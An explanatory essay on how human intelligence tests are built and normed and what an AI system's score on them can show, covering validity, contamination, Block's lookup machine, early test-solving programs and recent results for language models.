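# Intelligence tests for AI systems: what a score shows, and what happens when the system has trained on similar material

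## How intelligence tests work

Intelligence tests are standardised sets of short problems that psychologists use to compare people's mental abilities. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first one in France in 1905, to work out what kind of schooling would suit a child. Psychologists have since used such tests to diagnose intellectual disability, sort army recruits and study ageing. More recently, researchers, companies and journalists have also given them to AI systems and reported the results as IQs or as percentiles of the human population. What those figures mean depends on a procedure that psychologists designed for people.

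### The problems

Most tests mix several kinds of question or puzzle, called items. In a vocabulary item, the test taker explains what a word means. In a digit span item, the examiner reads out a string such as 7-2-9-4 and the test taker repeats it, sometimes backwards or in ascending order. In a number series, the test taker finds the next number. For example, 27 follows 3, 6, 11, 18 because the steps grow by two each time. In a verbal analogy, the test taker completes a comparison such as "glove is to hand as sock is to what?" The Army Alpha tests of the First World War already included number series and verbal analogies, according to *Cognition in Healthy Aging*.

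Matrix items use no words. The test taker sees a grid of figures with one cell empty and picks the missing figure from a handful of options. Here is a small one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ○ | □ □ | △ △ △ |
| Row 2 | □ | △ △ | ○ ○ ○ |
| Row 3 | △ | ○ ○ | ? |

The grid follows two rules. The number of figures rises from one to three along each row, so the empty cell needs three. Each shape occurs once in every row and column, and row 3 already has a triangle and circles, so the answer is three squares. A careful test writer would include two squares among the options, to catch people who find only the shape rule, and three triangles, to catch people who find only the number rule. Harder items use more rules or less obvious ones.

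Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed in 1936, consists entirely of such puzzles. The standard version has 60 multiple-choice puzzles in order of increasing difficulty. Because the test needs hardly any language, psychologists can give it to groups or individuals from about age five. They usually take the score as a measure of abstract reasoning.

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) tests a much wider range of abilities. A psychologist gives it to one person at a time. The fifth edition, the WAIS-5, came out in 2024 and has 20 subtests, each with its own kind of item. Seven of them make up the overall score, the full-scale IQ, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024). They are vocabulary, similarities (saying what two things have in common), block design (copying a pattern with cubes),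 matrix reasoning, figure weights (choosing what would balance a scale), digit sequencing and coding (copying symbols against the clock). The overall score is very repeatable. When 201 people took the test twice, about a month apart, their two sets of scores had a correlation of .93, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### From raw score to IQ

A raw score is a count of points. On its own it means little, since whoever wrote the test decided how hard to make it. What gives it meaning is a set of norms, the scores of a reference group of people. For the WAIS-5 the publisher, Pearson, tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024, and chose them to match the US census on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. An examiner compares each later test taker with the people of similar age in that sample, in two steps:

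z = (raw score − average of the reference group) ÷ standard deviation of the reference group

IQ = 100 + 15z

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their average. If 30-year-olds average 40 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 8, a 30-year-old who gets 48 points is one standard deviation above the average, so z is 1 and the IQ is 115. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of the age group scored lower. (On the WAIS, the examiner converts each subtest separately before combining them, but the principle is the same.) If the group instead averaged 50 points, with the same standard deviation, the same 48 points would give a z of −0.25 and an IQ of 96.

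*Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored all the adults in the WAIS-5 sample against the norms for ages 25 to 34. People aged 75 to 79 averaged a full-scale IQ of 86.8. Against their own age group they average 100, because the norms define each age group's average as 100.

Old norms also make IQs too high, because Americans' performance on these tests rose by about 3 IQ points a decade through the twentieth century. Psychologists call this trend the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. US guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability therefore subtract 0.3 points for every year since the test was normed, and in some criminal cases this adjustment can determine whether a state may execute a prisoner. The rise may be slowing. Winter and colleagues compared the scores of 186 people who had taken both the WAIS-5 and its 2008 predecessor, in counterbalanced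 order to even out the benefit of practice, and found a drift of only 1.2 points a decade.

An IQ is a rank among people, not an amount of anything. One could convert height to the same kind of scale and give a man who is one standard deviation taller than average a "height quotient" of 115. But he also has a height in centimetres, which would stay the same if everybody else grew. An IQ has no such measurement behind it. The scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 70. The step from 100 to 115 also may not be the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

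The ranks are also less reliable at the top. On a bell curve, only about one person in 740 scores above 145, so a sample the size of Pearson's would contain two or three such people. An IQ much higher than that depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the results of people the publisher has tested.

### The general factor and the abilities below it

It makes sense to add up scores for vocabulary, cube patterns and strings of digits because the skills are related. People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in their field.

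The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, *g*, accounts for it. In his model a person's score on test *j*, in standard-deviation units, has two parts:

score*ⱼ* = λ*ⱼ* × *g* + *e*ⱼ

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, λ*ⱼ* is the test's loading (how strongly the test reflects *g*), and *e*ⱼ is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. If these specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if tests A, B and C have loadings of .8, .7 and .6, their correlations should be .56 (A with B), .48 (A with C) and .42 (B with C).

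Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings that would reproduce them. In the example, the square of A's loading is .56 × .48 ÷ .42, which is .64, so the loading is .8. With many tests, no set of loadings fits perfectly, so software looks for the closest fit. The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a given test.

Every number in this procedure comes from differences between people, and the correlations cannot be computed from a single test taker's scores. A general factor in the scores therefore does not imply a general intelligence module in the brain. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) warns against confusing the two.

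One factor also leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and psychologists have proposed several ways to divide it up. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces the main ones. In 1938 Louis Thurstone named seven "primary mental abilities", among them verbal fluency and perceptual speed. In 1943 Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems where prior knowledge helps little, from crystallised ability, the use of what they have already learned.

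Crystallised and fluid scores diverge with age. In the ageing study, Winter and colleagues found that people aged 75 to 79 averaged 101.4 on verbal comprehension, a crystallised measure, and 83.5 on fluid reasoning, both against the norms for ages 25 to 34. The study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for decades, so differences between generations may explain part of the gap. Differences in schooling explain little of it, since the averages were 103.5 and 84.5 after adjusting for education.

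John Carroll's large factor-analytic survey of 1993 arranged abilities in three levels with *g* at the top. Cattell and his student John Horn kept the broad abilities and rejected *g*. As *Giftedness* recounts, Kevin McGrew merged the two schemes in 1997 into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, now the most widely recognised classification. Researchers disagree on how many broad abilities belong on its middle level. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17, while *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives the eight that usually appear, with more than 80 narrow abilities beneath them:

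| Broad ability | What it covers | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallised) | Knowledge and skills that a culture values | Explaining a word |
| Fluid reasoning | New problems that prior knowledge does not solve | Matrices, number series |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging information briefly | Repeating digits backwards |
| Learning efficiency | Storing new material | Learning pairs of pictures and names |
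| Retrieval fluency | Calling up stored material quickly | Naming as many animals as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Forming and transforming mental images | Copying a pattern with cubes |
| Auditory processing | Telling sounds apart and combining them | Blending speech sounds into a word |
| Processing speed | Doing simple tasks fast | Copying symbols against the clock |

*Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes fluid reasoning as focused attention to novel problems that prior knowledge cannot solve, and lists number series among the tests of it. Whether an item fits this description depends on the test taker's past, because the same number series is not novel to someone who has spent weeks practicing such problems.

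### What scores predict in people

Intelligence test scores are most strongly linked to schooling. *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* reports that Roth and colleagues pooled 240 samples with 105,185 people and found a correlation of .44 between test scores and grades. The correlation rises to .54 after correction for measurement error and for samples that leave out part of the normal range of ability. Correlations with standardised school tests are higher, from .61 to .77 in the studies that *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* cites. One likely reason is that grades build up over months and so also reflect motivation and self-control.

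For years the standard figure for the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was .51, from a 1998 paper by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to .31 in 2022, after objecting to the statistical corrections in the older analyses. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of .16 before correction and .22 after. Creative achievement is about as hard to predict. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of .16 across 30 studies.

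Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Intelligence test scores share 29% of their variation with school grades, using the corrected correlation, and about 5% with job performance. Such findings, all of which describe people, are part of a test's validity, which is the evidence for interpreting its scores in a particular way.

### The dispute over what *g* is

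Psychologists agree far more about the correlations than about their cause. Van der Maas and colleagues compare two ways of reading a common factor. It may be a real quantity that causes the correlations, as temperature causes a set of mediocre thermometers to give similar readings. Or it may be a summary, like an economic index, which combines figures that move together but causes none of them. If *g* is like temperature, researchers should be able to say what it is, but after a century they still haven't agreed on any of the candidates (brain size, working memory, speed of processing).

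In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and that this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. In process overlap theory, a recent version of this idea, general-purpose processes are involved in many more tests than specialised ones are. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* favours this theory, in which *g* is a statistical by-product of the correlations and explains nothing. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load heavily on *g*, while forward and backward digit span, which surely share most of their processes, often correlate only modestly. It is uncertain how robust those observations are.

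Van der Maas's own proposal, mutualism, adapts a model of population growth from ecology. Each ability *xᵢ* develops according to

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*

The first term is the ability's growth on its own, at a rate *aᵢ*, which levels off at a limit *Kᵢ* that depends on genes and environment. The second is the help it gets from every other ability *j*, with strength *Mᵢⱼ*, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier. In the simulations the limits are uncorrelated, so the abilities have no common source, but the adult abilities still end up positively correlated.

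Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabulary made larger gains in matrix reasoning, and those with better matrix reasoning made larger gains in vocabulary. Gilles Gignac argues against mutualism on the grounds that *g* is already stable from age three, when the abilities should not yet have had time to strengthen each other. Van der Maas and Kan reject his premise.

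Correlations between tests cannot alone show which account is right. For example, a mutualism model with equally strong links implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a one-factor model with equal loadings. On at least the last two accounts, abilities go together because of how human minds are built or how they develop, so they might not go together in a system with a different history.

### How a language model is trained and tested

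A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers collect an enormous body of training data, chiefly text from web pages, books and computer code, and have the model predict each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuations slightly more likely. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers and on problems where correct solutions earn a reward. The numbers normally stay fixed during a test. The tester gives the model a prompt, the input containing the item and any instructions, and marks the reply. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems, and researchers mostly report the result as the percentage of tasks solved. That percentage is a raw score, and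 converting it to an IQ requires norms from human test-takers.

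## The argument from a test score to an ability

Someone who learns that a colleague has an IQ of 120 can draw a few modest conclusions, because a century of research connects such scores with school grades and, more weakly, with performance at work. All of that research was on people, so similar conclusions about a chatbot with an IQ of 120 need some other support. People who read about the chatbot's score tend to draw those conclusions, and the score is calculated the same way as a person's, by counting the correct answers and finding the matching rank in the norms.

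### Validity

Psychologists call this kind of support evidence of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes four types of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a later outcome, such as exam results, and concurrent validity if they correlate with an outcome at about the same time. It has content validity if its items fairly sample some subject, as the questions in a driving theory test sample the rules of the road. Construct validity matters when a test is meant to measure something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability, so there is no such outcome or subject to check it against.

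Researchers have to check indirectly whether a test measures an ability, by using their theory to predict patterns in the scores and seeing whether those patterns appear. If matrix puzzles measure fluid reasoning, for example, matrix scores should correlate more strongly with number series scores than with vocabulary scores, and should fall in old age even when vocabulary scores don't. If a prediction fails, that is evidence against the test, the theory or both.

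Cronbach and Meehl also pointed out that researchers validate an inference from the scores, not the test itself. For example, two women might get the same middling score on an English vocabulary test. If one grew up in London, a psychologist can infer something about how much she has picked up over her life. If the other moved there from Hanoi a year ago, the psychologist would do better to infer that she learns languages fast.

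The psychologist Samuel Messick built his 1989 account of validity around this point. He defined validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they base on them. On this view, nobody can establish once and for all that IQ tests are valid, because the evidence has to cover the kind of test taker in question.

### Four premises

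The usual reading of a machine's score rests on an argument with four premises:

1. In people, a score on the test reflects a general ability.
2. In the machine, the score reflects the same ability.
3. The items were new to the machine.
4. The ability carries over to tasks outside the test.

If all four are true, a high score is good evidence that the machine has the ability and will do well at other tasks that require it.

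The evidence for premise 1 is the pattern of correlations between mental tests. The premise would be false for a test that measured something narrower, such as how fast people read the instructions. It would also need rewording if *g* is only a summary of the correlations, as process overlap theory and mutualism imply. In that case people have a set of abilities rather than a single general one, and a machine might have only some of them.

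Premise 2 would be false if the machine reached its answers without using the ability. In a digit span test, for example, people find long strings hard because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, so the longest string a person can repeat is evidence of their working memory. A voice recorder can play back a thousand digits, but that doesn't show how well it can handle several parts of a problem at once. The comparison is less obvious for language models, so researchers have to look at which items models and people get right and wrong.

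Premise 3 would be false if the machine had already been trained on the test items and their answers. This can happen by accident with a language model, because its training data may include web pages that reproduce the test. Researchers call this contamination. There are also in-between cases, where the machine was not trained on the items themselves but was trained on thousands like them.

Premise 4 would be false if the machine's skill did not extend beyond the test. Even in people, scores only partly predict performance on other tasks, and their correlations with job performance are weak. For a machine, these correlations are unknown until someone measures them.

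If a premise of the argument is false, the machine may still have the ability. Similarly, a student who steals the answer key may be brilliant, but her exam result is not evidence that she is.

### A test taker with the answer key

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently but has no intelligence. The machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so Block imagines programmers who write out every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense and record them all on tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies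 with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine would give a sensible reply to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man is bound to beat one of them or draw with both, even if he doesn't understand chess.

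Nobody could build Block's machine, because on deliberately rough assumptions it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If an unintelligent machine could conceivably have that capacity, the definition is wrong, and intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

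It would be easy to build a machine that did the same on an intelligence test. A program that recognised each puzzle in the standard version of Raven's matrices and looked up its answer in a table of 60 would get a perfect score, higher than nearly everybody's according to the test's norms. Premise 1 would still be true, since the test would still measure reasoning in people. But the items would not be new to the program, its score would reflect a complete table and any reasoning the test writer put into it instead of the program's own reasoning, and the program could not do anything else.

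The program with the answer key is easier to expose than Block's machine, because an examiner only has to change a few puzzles. No question that fits in an hour would expose Block's machine, so Block has to appeal to what happens inside it.

A bigger lookup table could handle some changes to the test items. Suppose every cell of a three-by-three grid contains one, two or three copies of a circle, square or triangle. Each cell then has nine possible contents, and the eight filled cells have 9⁸, or about 43 million, possible arrangements. A phone could store an answer for each. If the figures also come in three sizes and three shades, the number rises to 81⁸, nearly 2 quadrillion, and the table needs a data centre. The more possible items there are relative to what a system can store, the less likely it is that the system looked up the right answer. A language model likewise cannot be a lookup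 table for all conversations, because the possible conversations vastly outnumber its billions of adjustable numbers, but it could still be one for a particular published test.

Block answers two objections to his argument. The first is that it would rule out intelligence in any computer, since programmers are behind everything a computer does. Block replies that if programmers equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. The second objection is that the argument discriminates against minds unlike ours. Block replies that it rules out only one way of producing answers, so Martians who process information very differently from people could still be intelligent.

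### ANALOGY

Real programs are harder to judge because they work out their answers. ANALOGY, which Thomas Evans wrote as a graduate student at MIT in the early 1960s, was one of the first to attempt intelligence test items. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) explains how the program solves problems of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?"

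In one of his examples, figure A is a triangle with a rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B the dot has gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C is another closed shape with a Z inside it and a dot above. ANALOGY proceeds in four steps:

1. It splits each figure into separate objects and computes how they are related, for instance that the rectangle is inside the triangle.
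2. It checks which objects match across figures, allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of size. This tells it that the rectangle in B is the one from A.
3. It writes a rule that turns A into B: remove the dot, and move the rectangle from inside the triangle to its left.
4. It removes detail from the rule until the rule also turns C into one of the answers. Here it gets "remove the dot, and move the inner object to the left of the outer one", which leads to the answer with the Z to the left of the closed shape.

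Another of the five answers leaves the Z inside the shape and only removes the dot. A rule can also cover that answer, but it has to be vaguer because it can't specify where the inner object goes. ANALOGY selects the rule that keeps the most detail.

According to *Reasoning by Analogy*, the program scored about as well on such tests as a typical 16-year-old. It did not look up its answers in a stored table, and it could solve problems that Evans had not individually prepared it for. It therefore satisfies premise 3 much better than a program with the answer key does.

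Premise 2 is more doubtful. Evans typed each figure into ANALOGY by hand as a list of coordinates and curves, so the program never had to process a picture. He thought a scanner and a fairly simple program could do that job, which most people find effortless anyway. More seriously, Evans decided beforehand which relations and transformations the program should consider. A person who takes the test has to notice that "inside" and "left of" matter and that colour, say, does not. Evans had done this for ANALOGY, so its score partly reflected his ability.

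Premise 4 fails completely, since a 16-year-old with the same score can also follow a story or plan a trip, and Evans's program could do neither. Evans did write the rule-finding half of the program so that it made no use of geometry, and he hoped that reasoning by analogy would play a part in far more sophisticated programs. In *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems*, Tomai, Lovett and colleagues later solved the same kinds of problems from hand-drawn sketches, using mostly general-purpose software. A program built for one test and a program built from more widely useful parts can thus give the same correct answers, so the score does not distinguish them.

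### A short program with an ordinary IQ

Forty years after ANALOGY, Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, gave IQ tests to a program of about 960 lines of Perl code. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, add that the program was a third-year student project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

The program first searches the question for keywords. For example, if it finds "what" or "insert" together with "number" or "series", it treats the question as a number series. It then tries a short list of patterns common in IQ tests, such as adding a constant (7, 10, 13, 16), multiplying by a constant (3, 6, 12, 24) or adding the last two numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8). If one fits, the program uses it to continue the series. The other kind of question it can handle asks for letters that finish one word and start another,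 as "se" does for "wi" and "nt" (wise, sent). For these, the program just checks the possibilities against a list of 25,143 words.

Sanghi and Dowe tried it on twelve tests, eight of them by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and several of the others from websites:

| Test | Program's IQ | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tests by Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| A.C.E. IQ test | 108 | 100 |
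| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A Norwegian test | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |

The program's average IQ over the twelve tests was 96.27. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a format it could read. For questions it could not take, such as picture puzzles, they gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average, which is a fifth of a point for a question with five options. The arithmetic is fair, but part of the IQ therefore comes from questions the program never received.

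The spread of the program's scores is as informative as the average. The highest and lowest scores are 53.5 points apart, more than three and a half standard deviations. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but the program did well on tests that relied on number patterns and badly on tests that relied on general knowledge and language. Its scores therefore depend on the mix of questions in each test.

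Its success also shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo stress that the program passed tests it had not seen before. But Sanghi and Dowe had analysed IQ tests from the same sources as those in the table, found which types of item keep coming up, and written the program for some of those types. So it had methods for those types even if every item was new to it. For the argument to work, "new" has to mean that neither the test taker nor its programmer had a method ready for that type of item.

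The program could not answer most IQ questions outside these types or hold a conversation, and a small change of wording could make it fail. Sanghi and Dowe leave readers free to call it intelligent, but they suggest another explanation, which is that giving an IQ test takes little more intelligence than reading out a list of questions with known answers. The judge in a Turing test, by contrast, can follow up on a suspicious reply.

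### Should machines take IQ tests?

At about the same time, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, argued that AI research should adopt such tests as its goal. They called this "psychometric AI" and defined it as the attempt to build systems that perform at least solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. Their robot, PERI, had mastered block design, the Wechsler subtest that uses cubes. PERI breaks the target pattern into pieces, searches for a block that matches each piece and puts the blocks together with its mechanical arm. In seconds, it also solved a commercial block puzzle that could take a clever person half an hour.

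Like ANALOGY, PERI used a method that people had devised for the task. Bringsjord and Schimanski admit that their approach would be untenable if the tests consisted only of geometric analogies, so they rely on the breadth of the tests. The Wechsler test includes questions such as why car tyres are made of rubber rather than plastic, which a trick for copying patterns can't answer. They also wanted PERI eventually to pass tests it had never seen.

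Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, took up the idea after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. In *A challenge to Watson* (2011), he offered to have intelligence researchers put together a unique battery of tests for any computer, to give it an actual IQ. The challenge had two levels. At the lower level, programmers could give the computer data and then add routines for organising it. At the higher level, they had to finish all the algorithms before the computer received any data, and the computer then had to organise the information by itself, as people do. Only a computer that passed at this higher level could count as "truly intelligent".

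The design addresses two of the problems with the older programs. A new test battery rules out stored answers, and the higher level limits how much of the thinking the programmers can do in advance.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the Perl program had already met something like the challenge, and that this was a reason to distrust the challenge. Detterman's colleagues could find tests that the program would fail and an average person would pass, but somebody could then improve the program, and the psychologists would need new tests. Websites have the same problem with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove that they are human. Tests that survive this process are good at telling people from current machines, but they are not necessarily good measures of intelligence.

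They also object that there is no population of machines to serve as a reference group. A programmer can make a machine do almost anything, so the idea of an "average" machine makes no sense, and without a population there are no correlations from which to compute a general factor. One cannot assume that the human results carry over to machines. Number series load heavily on *g* in people, but a toy program can solve them. Computers in 2012 still could not read distorted letters, a task that presumably has little to do with *g*. One could even write a program that gets the hard items right and the easy ones wrong.

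Detterman has a good answer to part of this objection. A machine's IQ does not require norms for machines, because it is defined by where the machine's raw score would fall among people's scores. The objection is stronger against inferring the machine's other abilities from its IQ. If the machine's abilities do not correlate as people's do, its rank on the test is weak evidence of its rank on anything else.

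Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think some human tests are better than anything AI researchers had produced, and they mean the "yet" in their title. For unknown machines they want "universal" tests that assume nothing about the test taker and derive the difficulty of each item mathematically. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo had helped to build a test that ranked the difficulty of sequences by the length of the shortest program that generates them. It still assumed many things about the test taker. People's results on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the Perl program could do slightly better than people on that test too, so defining difficulty mathematically did not stop a specialised program from scoring well.

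*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2016) reviewed about thirty programs from ANALOGY onwards, half of which had appeared since 2011. Very few could handle more than one kind of test. Many of their creators had built part or even most of the solution in by hand, and several wanted to understand human thinking, not to measure AI. The review also points out that doing well on a broad range of tests may not show general ability. A programmer could write thirty specialised solvers and a small program that passes each question to the right one. This "big switch" would score well without being any more general than its parts. The reviewers therefore recommend software that keeps generating new problems, including new kinds made by combining old ones.

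A single language model can now attempt, in ordinary English, any item that fits in a prompt, and can also write code and summarise reports. Critics therefore cannot dismiss its score, as they could the Perl program's, on the grounds that it does nothing else. Language models also come closer to Detterman's higher level than the programs of 2011 did, because a general learning algorithm organises the data for them. The main doubts now are whether the items were new to the model and whether its score reflects the same ability as a person's score does. Gignac (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, argued that the evidence supported describing such systems in terms of "artificial achievement" and expertise rather than artificial intelligence.

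By 2025 some researchers were urging their colleagues to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They argue that psychologists calibrated these tests for humans, and that using them on AI without fresh validation is a mistake about what they measure. They add that models may have trained on the items, that the tests carry cultural biases and that trivial changes to a prompt can alter the score. They want new tests for AI, either adapted from psychometric methods or built from scratch. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, similarly complains that the media mislead the public when they rate AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams.

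The demand for fresh validation follows directly from Cronbach and Meehl, but it doesn't justify a ban on using human tests for AI systems. If validity belongs to an interpretation, researchers can investigate whether a human test supports a particular conclusion about a particular kind of model, and sometimes it may. Human tests also come with a large body of results from people who took the same items, which a new AI test lacks. And a test made for AI needs nearly the same argument. Its designers still have to show that the score reflects the intended ability, that the items were new to the system, and that the ability carries over to other tasks.

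Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather do without a hidden ability. They propose to measure generality, which they first define as a model's expected performance over a whole range of tasks:

*E*(*M*) = average of *f*(*M*, *t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*M*, *t*) is how well model *M* does on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* gives the probability of each task coming up. They add that the average is not enough, since one model may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails easy ones. This approach avoids the question of whether models have anything like *g*, so it doesn't need premises 1 and 2, but it still needs a form of premise 4. Nobody can test a model on every task in *Q*, so evaluators test it on a sample and infer how it will do on the rest. If the developers trained it on the kinds of task in the sample,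 the estimate will be too high.

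## Whether a score means the same for a model as for a person

Premise 2 is that a test score reflects the same ability in a machine as in a person. Psychologists faced a version of this question long before language models existed, because they compare groups of people who differ in language, sex or country. For such comparisons to be fair, a test must meet a condition they call measurement invariance.

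### Equal ability, equal chance

Suppose an arithmetic test includes a word problem about batting averages. Take some Americans and some Germans who are equally good at arithmetic. If 70% of the Americans solve the problem and only 50% of the Germans do, the item partly measures how much people know about baseball. An item is invariant if this never happens, at any level of ability:

P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

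This means that among test takers of equal ability, the chance of a correct answer is the same in every group. The groups' average scores may still differ, but only because their abilities differ.

Researchers check for invariance with the factor model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how this would work for AI. For each group, one estimates

score*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × ability + *e*ᵢ

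Here λ*ᵢ* is the loading of item *i*, as in Spearman's model, and α*ᵢ* is the expected score on that item for someone of average ability. If α differs between the groups, one group gets extra points for the same ability. If λ differs, the item reflects the ability more strongly in one group than in the other. Either way, test takers from different groups with equal scores may not be equally able.

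Sühr and colleagues tried this on a personality questionnaire. One of its statements, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was .60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the differences in their answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4 filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was .25, which corresponds to about 6%. The comparison is a little strange, because 100 runs of one model differ only by chance, unlike 470 different people. The researchers accept that treating a model as a population is disputable.

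Other researchers have found that personality questionnaires work differently in models than in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. But personality questionnaires have no right answers, and a tendency to agree cannot raise a score on matrix puzzles, so researchers need separate evidence to show whether intelligence tests also work differently in models.

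### Digit span

Digit span shows most clearly how invariance can fail. People hear the digits once and have to remember them, but a language model receives them in its prompt and computes each word of its reply from the whole prompt, so it still has the digits when it repeats them. This is much like reading them off a card. If two people had the same working memory, and one could read nine digits off a card while the other only heard them, the reader would get them right almost every time and the listener would often fail.

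*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) reports how ten language models did on digit span when researchers at Google tested them. All ten repeated nine digits, the longest string in the test, which only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can do. But one of them, a small model called Gemini Nano, could reverse no more than three digits and failed every item that asked it to sort a mixture of letters and numbers. Its forward span was six digits longer than its backward span, a gap found in about 1% of people. So although a forward span of nine is good evidence about a person's working memory, it gave the researchers no information about Nano's.

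The researchers acknowledge that turning spoken tests into prompts sometimes gave the models an advantage. It could also work against them, because the instructions still contained words like "Listen". Some models replied that they were text-based assistants and could not hear the numbers, which in a person would indicate a hearing problem rather than a poor memory.

Models do have limits on such tasks, but with much longer strings than people do. In a follow-up study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of up to 1,600 digits and asked them to pick the matching string from four options. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, got 67% of these items right, and 39% when it had to find the string in reverse. The later Gemini 3.0 Flash got every item right in both versions. An error in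 a string of several hundred digits probably has a different cause from a person's error in a string of eight.

People can also be tested with the same help as the models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should not reopen a box known to be empty. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable errors. Eleven people averaged .90 from memory and .98 with a record of their earlier moves. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. The models lose points because they fail to use information they have been given, whereas people mainly forget where they have looked.

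### Wechsler scores

The first widely read result from a clinical test came in 2023, when the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT part of the third edition of the Wechsler test. *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, published in Scientific American, reports a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 people in the norm sample. The score is an estimate based on five of the eleven subtests: vocabulary, similarities, comprehension, general information and arithmetic. Roivainen left out digit span, reasoning that ChatGPT had no short-term memory of the relevant kind, and the five nonverbal subtests, because it had no eyes, ears or hands.

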